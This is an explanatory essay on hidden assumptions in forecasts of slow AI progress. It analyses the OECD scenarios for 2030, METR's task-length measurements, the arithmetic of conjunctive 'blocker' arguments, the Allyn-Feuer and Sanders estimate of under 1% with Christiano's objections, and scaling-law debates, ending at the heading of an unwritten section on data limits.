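# Hidden assumptions in confident forecasts of slow AI progress and gradual adoption

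## What forecasts of slow AI progress claim and how to count their premises

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival run from the late 2020s to the 2050s and beyond, and some people doubt it will arrive at all. Many economists, computer scientists and commentators expect it near the late end of that range, some with great confidence. Some of them think present methods of building AI will run out of data, electricity or ideas. Others expect very able machines fairly soon, but think firms will adopt them as slowly as factories adopted the electric motor. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the other.

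### Slow capability and slow diffusion

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the technology's wider spread, including the changes to firms, laws and habits that come with it. "AI progress will be slow" can mean that capability will grow slowly, or that capable AI will diffuse slowly. If a hospital takes four years to approve a diagnostic program, that is evidence about diffusion, but not about how good the next program will be.

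*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, divides the path from AI capability to social change into three stages. In the first, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, widely used products and workflows include that capability. The third, societal transformation, begins only when productivity, jobs or national security change measurably and on a large scale. AI researchers typically forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The gap appears even within one profession. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people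 at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A person can therefore expect fast progress at one stage and slow progress at another. Sarma and colleagues call one group "economic skeptics". These people may expect rapid technical progress but still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later because of regulation, the cost of reorganising firms, a shortage of robots or political opposition. The reverse view gets less attention but is just as coherent. Someone could believe that AI models are close to the limit of their abilities and still expect upheaval, because they think existing systems are useful and most firms have hardly begun to use them.

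The stages may also interact. If capable systems can help firms install them, by rewriting old software or learning a company's procedures, then faster progress in capability also speeds up diffusion, and a forecaster cannot estimate the two separately. Sarma and colleagues treat this as an open dispute. Electrification took two to four decades after factories first adopted it to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Neither fact settles the dispute, because people who expect rapid diffusion have in mind systems far more capable than any whose adoption has been measured.

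### The official scenarios for 2030

Official bodies have tried to map the range of possible outcomes without choosing among them. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, sets out four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. For each scenario, the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of software task that the best systems would finish more than half the time. Length is measured as the time a human expert would need.

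| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Task length, mid-2030 | Assumption behind the number | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025: quick, unreliable, in need of close human help | 4 hours | A plateau at twice the 2025 level | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
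| Progress continues | Expert collaborators on month-long digital projects | 24 days | Doubling at the 2025 rate | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people at cognitive tasks | Over a month | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly described something between "slows" and "continues", and thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

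Their evidence stops in October 2025, and the numbers, which rest on tests by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, quickly became outdated. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, gives a later METR figure of about 12 hours as of February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. That is three times the level in the "stalls" scenario for mid-2030. METR's next update, on public models, came in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The "2 days" in the OECD's "slows" scenario for mid-2030 appears to mean 48 hours of work, since 24 days fits a seven-month doubling only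 if a day means 24 hours. A working week is some 40 hours, so on that reading models in late 2026 have almost reached the "slows" level.

These measurements are rough. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, this time including the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 still leaves about 17 hours, well above the 4 hours of the "stalls" scenario.

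Progress could still stall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it could continue until 2027 and then stop. But a stall that began now would leave capability at a much higher level than their scenario describes, and they expect existing systems to keep spreading even if capability does not improve at all.

GO-Science also treats capability and adoption as separate axes. In two of its five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Adoption is limited in "Slow Burn", and the economic gain is minimal. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, the economic gain is modest and many people lose their jobs. The remaining scenarios cover continued progress, with or without mass displacement of workers, and a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who has shown that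 progress in capability will slow therefore still has to show that adoption will be limited before concluding that little will change.

### Finding a hidden premise

A hidden premise is an unstated assumption that an argument's conclusion depends on. A reader can find one by supposing that every stated premise is true and asking what could still make the conclusion false. For each possibility the reader finds, the argument has a hidden premise that rules it out.

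One argument for slow progress has two stated premises, that AI models lack good judgement and that running a company or a laboratory requires it. Its conclusion is that AI will not transform the economy before 2040. The first premise has some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A plausible reason for this weakness is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

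Even if both premises are true, AI might still transform the economy before 2040. Models might acquire judgement in 2031, since the first premise concerns only the present. People might supply the judgement while AI does nearly everything else. Or checkable work, such as software and chip design, might be a large enough part of the economy to transform the rest. The argument holds only if all three possibilities are false, but none of them appears in it.

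Finding these gaps does not refute the argument, because a hidden premise may be true. A sceptic who states and defends that premise strengthens the argument. Each gap is also best filled with the weakest premise that makes the conclusion follow. The argument above needs only the claim that machines will not have enough judgement by some point before 2040, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they will never have it.

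### The arithmetic of blockers

A forecast that transformative AI will arrive by a given date is conjunctive: it is true only if every one of several things is true. Capability must keep growing, someone must build the chips and power stations, and firms must put the systems to use. The probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities, where a conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened:

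P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This product comes out too low when there are many stages and the numbers are badly judged, an error that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The formula is still correct, and it seems to favour the sceptic. The denial of a conjunctive claim is disjunctive, so if A, B or C fails, transformative AI does not arrive on time. A sceptic therefore needs only one blocker, an obstacle that alone would keep AI from becoming transformative by the date in question.

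A blocker, however, is a conjunctive claim too. For lack of judgement to be a blocker, the deficit must be real. It must matter, in the sense that transformation depends on the missing ability. It must last until the date. And there must be no way round it. Suppose a sceptic is 75% sure of the first premise, and 75% sure of each later one given those before it. Then the probability that judgement is a blocker is

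0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.32

Someone who finds every step of an argument fairly convincing should thus give its conclusion about one chance in three.

Sceptics usually have more than one blocker in mind, which helps their case because any one of them would be enough to slow progress. Suppose there are five, each with a 32% chance of holding. If they are independent, so that learning whether one holds wouldn't change our estimate for the others, the probability that all five fail is 0.68^5, or about 15%. That leaves an 85% chance that at least one holds and progress is slow. If instead either all five hold or none does, the chance of slow progress is 32%, the same as with one blocker.

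| Confidence in each premise | One blocker, or five that stand or fall together | Five independent blockers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 50% |
| 75% | 32% | 85% |
| 90% | 66% | 99.5% |

Most real cases lie between the two right-hand columns, because arguments for slow progress often share a premise. One obvious candidate is that AI will do little to remove the obstacles to its own progress. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, would weaken several of these obstacles at once, because the same research might give models better judgement, reduce the data they need and help them learn faster on the job. This possibility is no longer purely theoretical. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two.

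Suppose that all five blockers need this premise, that it has a probability of 75%, and that each blocker's other three premises are independent of everything else. The chance of slow progress is then 70%. It can never exceed 75%, however many blockers of the same kind the sceptic adds, because they all fail if the shared premise is false. A forecast of slow progress is more secure if it relies on different kinds of obstacles. A shortage of transformers for the electricity grid and a law that requires a human doctor's signature have less in common than two weaknesses of the same language model.

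High confidence in slow progress is therefore possible, but it requires either one nearly certain blocker or several that really are independent. To reach 90% with a single blocker, a forecaster must be about 97% sure of each of its four premises. With five independent blockers, 78% confidence in each premise is enough. These percentages are illustrations, and the list of blockers may be incomplete. An obstacle that nobody has thought of would make slow progress more likely than the calculation suggests.

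### Four questions for any argument

The four links of a blocker translate into questions that work on arguments about data, robots, productivity or electricity alike:

1. What does the argument hold fixed?
2. What does it treat as necessary for transformative AI?
3. Which ways round does it rule out?
4. For how long must all this remain true?

A forecast of slow AI progress may hold fixed the ability of today's models, the price of using them, the number of people working on a problem or current law. This is often a sensible way to isolate an effect, but it becomes a problem when the result is used to forecast a world in which those things change. Forecasts of fast progress can be questioned in the same way, though they usually hold fixed a rate of growth, such as a doubling every 3.6 months.

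The fact that human experts rely on an ability does not show that a machine needs it to produce the same result, or that the economy needs machines to have it. An argument that an ability is necessary may rule out a workaround with evidence, rule it out by assertion, or not mention it. Only evidence against the workaround should make anyone much more confident in the argument.

How much a delay supports a forecast of slow adoption depends on the forecast's date. Bengio and colleagues note that diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. That delay is a serious obstacle to adoption by 2030, but a forecast that adoption will still be limited in 2045 needs other reasons to account for well over a decade of further delay.

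## Ten probabilities multiplied to under 1%: the 2023 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Unlike most forecasts of slow AI progress, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) states all its premises. It was an entry in a contest that the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy held on the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They named ten things that had to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

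Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI in the twenty years to 2043 and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, but they doubted that so many things could all go right in two decades. Sanders later offered 3% for 2053 as a quick guess.

### A high bar and ten steps

The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do almost any work of economic or strategic value, for about what a human worker costs or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. This definition is stricter than one that requires only the impact of the industrial revolution, because AI could have that impact while people still did much of the work. Sanders said that they would have given a higher probability under a looser definition, such as AI that doubles world output.

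Each probability in their chain is conditional on the earlier steps. The last column gives the product up to that point.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
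| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

"AI-caused delay" includes the possibility that an expensive but very able AGI might itself advise people to slow down.

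None of the ten probabilities is extreme, and their geometric mean is 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%, and reaching 50% requires an average of 93% per step.

The definition also accounts for much of the result. One reader pointed out that the contest's organisers were really interested in AI as a threat to human survival, and that a superhuman AI could pose that threat even if it were expensive and had no robots. Removing the cost and robot steps raises the product to 4%, and also removing the step on chips and power raises it to 9%.

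### The brain estimate behind the 16%

The cost step has the lowest probability of the ten. To estimate it, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered how much computation an early AGI would need and how cheap computation could become by 2043.

They took the human brain as their yardstick and put its useful work at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. The figure draws on research in which an artificial neural network learned to imitate a single biological neuron. Such networks need a surprising amount of computation, and Sanders accepted a summary of the estimate as about a million operations a second for each synapse, a connection between neurons. A brain has some 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so

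10^6 × (10^14 to 10^15) = 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so matching the brain estimate would take between 100,000 and a million of them. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, or 10,000 to 100,000 times the $25 target. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore asked for a combined improvement of about five orders of magnitude from software and hardware.

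Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probability over requirements for AGI from roughly 10^16 to 10^25 operations a second, rather than assuming that it must use as much computation as a brain. For each level, they judged how likely chips were to become cheap enough. The 16% is the weighted average of those likelihoods.

Nearly all of the 16% probability for the cost step comes from the low end of the range. If chips become 100 times more cost-effective by 2043, roughly in line with recent trends, the remaining factor of 1,000 must come from software. AGI would then have to run on about a thousandth of the computation estimated for the brain, or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave improvements that large a chance of around 20%. Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. Raising that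 probability from 16% to 36% would bring the final forecast to 0.9%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and the case for multiplying

Several readers recognised what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

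Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments that multiply the probabilities of many stages. First, forecasters estimate the probability of each later stage from today's world, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Second, they treat a stage as necessary although there are ways around it. Third, people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable, which tempts motivated sceptics to add more.

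One reply to this criticism is that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, however many stages there are. Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. His request for more examples is reasonable. One surprising election shows that a forecaster can go wrong this way, but it is weak evidence of how often the method does worse than a direct guess at the overall probability.

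The method is easy to get wrong because each later probability should assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which can raise it a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is hard, with each of ten steps having a 50% chance of success, and a 20% chance that it is easy, with each step having a 90% chance. Before any step is attempted, each has a 58% chance of success, and 0.58^10 is 0.4%, which happens to be Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's answer. But each success is evidence that AGI is easy. After nine successes, the tenth has an 89% chance, and the correct probability of all ten succeeding is 7%. Using 58% for every step therefore understates the probability by a factor of more than sixteen.

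### Did the authors avoid these errors?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the objection in advance. They said their steps covered alternative routes because the steps were generic and assumed no particular algorithm or design. They firmly committed to only one technical claim, which they defended at length: AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors from capital-intensive factories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that making their probabilities conditional changed several of them a good deal. They assumed that people in a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today and would already have very cheap, efficient chips. They also assumed greater risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and a smaller risk from natural pandemics. When accused of overconfidence, Sanders replied that the small product came from their uncertainty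 about each step, and that a forecaster who gives AGI good odds has to be much surer of many more things.

This defence is partly successful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders plainly did try to condition each step on the earlier ones, and a 46% chance of massive growth in chip and power production is generous by the usual pace of construction. But it is hard to think through everything that would be different in a world where the earlier steps had happened. One critic noted that much of the war risk came from a possible invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, although the previous step had already assumed an enormous expansion of chip production, perhaps elsewhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that their odds might be too closely tied to the present location of the factories.

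The same critic also pointed out that the chain includes five events that could derail AGI but none that could put it back on course. A race between great powers, an investment boom, or an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs might do so. If three such events each have a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise be off course, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had given these scenarios no explicit probability and that including them led to much higher numbers, which is a serious concession because their forecast depends on having missed no important route.

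The 14% estimate has a weakness too, because adding up many routes to an event can lead to the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If ten separate routes each have a 1% chance and a forecaster gives each 5%, the total comes to 50% instead of 10%. Lowering the three rescue events from 5% to 1% each reduces the estimate for AGI from 14% to about 3%. One reason to keep them low is that, if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the first five steps, most worlds miss the 2043 deadline by decades, and a sudden boom would have to make up that time. People rarely write such sums out and are more likely to say that there are many ways for something to happen, which leaves the listener to overestimate the total.

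### Christiano's objections and Sanders's replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote the most detailed criticism in a comment under the authors' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sanders answered it section by section.

Christiano first asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. Computing power can often make up for a poor algorithm, so whether people "have the algorithms" for AGI depends on how much computing power you assume they have, and the third step already covered the price of computing power. Sanders explained that the 60% was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. This definition makes the first step clearer, but it also brings in the cost of computing power, so the same difficulty may count twice.

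Christiano argued that learning at human speed would be enough. People acquire most physical skills within ten years and new ones within tens of hours. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI in parallel, and he thought ten thousand copies should cut the elapsed time at least tenfold. Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but thought interaction with the real world would be the bottleneck. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned quickly because a computer can simulate a board and work out who has won. An AI learning to teach swimming or run a company has to wait for the results of its earlier decisions, and running more copies does not shorten the wait. Sanders also said the 40% depended on the date, because if AGI arrived in 2038, only a few years would be left to train it for everything else.

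Christiano most doubted the estimate of the brain's computing power. He argued that if a biological neuron does the work of millions of artificial operations, machines should need vastly more computing power than they have to match human vision. Yet they already matched people on many visual tests. He thought estimates more than a thousand times lower were plausible. Sanders said he did not believe that AI had to simulate neurons precisely or that it could not outdo the brain, and that arguments could fairly easily move him to a somewhat lower figure. When Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, which run on a tiny fraction of the computing power estimated for the brain, Sanders called it an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the forecast. He thought much of the brain's computation might go towards generalising from a few examples, which the cars could not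 do.

Christiano's deepest objection was to the multiplication itself. If five independent quantities are each as likely to be above average as below it, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2. If AGI needs enough progress in total, and unusually good software can make up for mediocre chips or clumsy robots, then requiring each factor to meet its own threshold excludes most of the ways to succeed. Sanders replied that the framework used conditional probabilities. That does not answer the objection, because the 1 in 32 is also a correct product of conditional probabilities, but it is the chance that every quantity is above average rather than the chance that their sum is. Christiano did withdraw part of the complaint after finding that the cost step already allowed better software to offset expensive hardware. Allyn-Feuer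 and Sanders add up contributions within that step, as he recommended, but not between steps.

Readers also misunderstood the derailment steps. The 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought most wars would not. They put the risk as high as 30% because their other estimates implied that AGI would probably arrive close to the deadline, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss it. Sanders added that if AGI turned out to be easy, and so came early, such events would be much less likely to derail it.

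By the end, both men agreed that they differed mainly over how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders thought that laboratories were limited more by money and chips for experiments than by a shortage of clever people. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, the company would have the equivalent of 800, which he did not think would transform the field. He thought even a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity might not be "path-breaking". Christiano expected automated research to shorten the path to AGI radically. The dispute continues. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists among its evidence an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says in the title that a real fourfold gain at Anthropic would make him shorten his own forecasts radically. METR has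 tentatively found that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. This falls short of the explosive growth that Sanders doubted, but it comes long before any system has met the contest's definition.

### Algorithms, learning and cost in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their estimates in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. Most of the evidence since then concerns the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 3.8%.

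Algorithms have improved considerably since 2023. In METR's tests, leading models now complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, and 80,000 Hours cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Neither result shows that AI can learn nearly any human task, but with seventeen years to go, a 40% chance that the necessary algorithms will still be missing in 2043 is harder to defend than it was.

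The evidence on cost is a bigger problem for the forecast because it bears directly on the brain estimate. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces. Developers of the leading models mostly keep their sizes secret, but suppose one has a trillion active parameters and produces 100 tokens a second. It performs 2 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 1/500,000 of even the low end of the brain estimate. At the illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, $25 an hour buys fifty times that capacity. Even if chips cost several times as much or run well below their peak speed, a model of this size can run for less than $25 an hour.

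The brain estimate was therefore a poor guide to cost for work that models can already do, though it could still prove right for the rest. No AI yet does nearly all human work, so nobody can observe what one would cost, and the missing abilities might be the ones that need the most computation. Long tasks also take repeated attempts and human checking, which add to the cost. Still, the arithmetic supports a cost probability well above 16%, though how far above depends on the missing abilities.

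Of the authors' doubts, those about learning have held up best. METR found weak judgement in its November tests, which fits Sanders's contrast between AlphaZero, whose results a computer can check, and the swimming teacher. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, presenter Rob Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd. They include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

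A reader who disagrees with the authors on these steps can see at once what follows:

| Change to the authors' numbers | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Learning 90% instead of 40% | 0.9% |
| Cost 80% instead of 16% | 2.0% |
| Both | 4.5% |
| Both, and a 70% chance of avoiding every derailment instead of 38% | 8.3% |
| Algorithms, learning and cost all certain, the rest unchanged | 10.4% |

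The 4.5% figure leaves the derailment probabilities unchanged, although by Sanders's own reasoning the chance of avoiding derailment should rise if AGI is easier to build and so likelier to arrive early. The fifth row allows for that. The last row shows how much of the forecast depends on things other than software. Even if the first three steps are certain, the overall probability is only about 10%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave robots 60%, chips and power 46%, and avoiding every derailment 38%.

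## Scaling walls and data limits

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a low probability by listing ten things that all had to go right. A simpler argument for slow progress is that most of the gains since 2018 came from training larger models on more text with more computing power, so progress should slow if that one method stops working. Since 2022 people have announced at least three times that AI was hitting such a wall, each time with some real evidence. As models grow, each extra unit of computing power brings a smaller gain, and the supply of human writing is finite. But concluding that AI will stop becoming more useful requires several more premises.

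### The million-fold cost of halving an error

A language model first learns by guessing the next token of a text, over and over, a stage called pre-training. Its error, which researchers call loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the token that really came next. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links this error to the computing power, data and model size that go into training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

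L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error, C is the computing power and A is a constant. L∞ is the minimum error, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks as C grows.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the curve without a floor. They found an exponent of 0.05 for computing power. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave out the floor get about the same number. To halve the error, computing power must therefore grow by a factor of

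2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, works through this arithmetic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) and calls the result poor but predictable scaling. The computing power behind leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a million-fold increase takes ten years. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends increased effective computing power twelvefold a year, which shortens the ten years to less than six. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have already halved the error once through a million-fold increase in computing power and that a third halving is probably out of reach.

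Because error cannot fall below the floor, a small percentage reduction can be a large share of the possible improvement. Suppose a model's error is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7. Reducing the error to 1.9 is a gain of only 5%, but it removes a third of the error that any model could remove. The curve could also bend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this but noted that performance must flatten before the error reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description of the data, since the slope differs from one setting to another.

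### From lower error to useful ability

Buyers care about what a model can do, not its average error on the next token. An argument that goes from diminishing returns in error to diminishing returns in ability must assume that ability improves no faster than error falls. Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (November 2024) makes a similar step by analogy, arguing that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and reads a hundred more will probably not know even twice as much economics. That seems right, but the analogy leaves out that a student who has read ten textbooks can still become a far better economist by working through problems.

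Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how small gains can add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
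| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

If a model's accuracy on each step rose from 99% to 99.9%, a single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model could do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

However, the formula supports optimists less than it seems to. When mistakes are rare, task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving that rate. If mistakes per step fell only as fast as training error does, each doubling would take a million times the computing power. METR has measured task length doubling every few months. Either mistakes per step have fallen much faster than training error, or models have learned to correct their mistakes, which the formula does not account for.

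In a deliberately simple test, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Almost every model got the first step right. But when models had to answer immediately, even the best of them in the main experiment was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. In a separate test of how many steps a model could do in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. R1, a version of the same model that writes out its reasoning before answering, managed over 100. The two have the same pre-training, so the difference came from what DeepSeek did after pre-training.

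The relationship between training error and ability varies from task to task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Some of this irregularity may come from measuring error as an average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the errors on individual tokens instead, and it predicted performance on 66 tasks 44% better than the standard method. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same error have about the same abilities, but only if they were pre-trained on the same data.

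This makes confident extrapolation hard for both sides. Useful abilities may keep improving even when error falls slowly, and a smooth scaling curve does not guarantee that any particular ability will appear.

### Marcus in 2022

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, and that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and a colleague had also asked GPT-3 to continue a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies.

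GPT-4 came out a year later. OpenAI had accurately predicted its final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, so the scaling trend had still held. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 to over 86% for several models by 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. Reasoning, one of the areas where Marcus had seen scaling falter, later improved a great deal.

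Marcus stood by the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, writing that he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is still open, and later progress gives it some support, because much of that progress came from new training methods as well as from size. Some also came from the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods that Marcus recommended, such as AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic reasoning engine. But the essay's suggestion that scaling was already running out in 2022 was wrong, although Marcus had hedged it with "may" and "perhaps".

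### The disappointing training runs of 2024

In November 2024 a Bloomberg article, republished by TechCentral, cited evidence from inside AI companies that their new models were falling short of expectations. OpenAI's Orion did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. Google's next Gemini model was also below expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

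Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, as telling Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling". Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* described spreading concern about a slowdown or even a burst bubble.

These reports relied on anonymous sources and compared the models with unpublished expectations. None described a model that had failed to improve. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI staff said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. They complained that the overall improvement from GPT-4 to Orion looked smaller than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

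OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later discontinued it. Bengio and colleagues note that its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws. A model could therefore follow those laws and still not be worth the cost, which is good evidence of diminishing economic returns to pre-training. It would be evidence of a general slowdown only if larger pre-training runs were the only way to turn computing power into ability. OpenAI had already shown another way in September 2024 with o1, a model that spent extra time computing an answer before replying. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a post quoted by DevX that talk of an end to scaling was premature, because letting models compute for longer worked and companies had barely begun to exploit it. Much of the next year's progress did come from this method.

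### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Many users and commentators were disappointed, and some took this as another sign that progress was levelling off. But they had already seen several models in between, including the reasoning model o3 four months earlier, so GPT-5 could be a small improvement on o3 and still a large one on GPT-4.

The measurements looked better than the reviews. In the running-total test, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could execute over 2,100 steps, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 models could complete software tasks of up to about two and a half hours with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, METR's figure was about a working week, sixteen times as long. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard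 academic questions, rose from about 8% for o1 to 35% for GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5.

Scores on these tests did not plateau afterward. But the tests consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so the scores are weaker evidence about the kinds of work where users may have felt the disappointment most.

### When will the human text run out?

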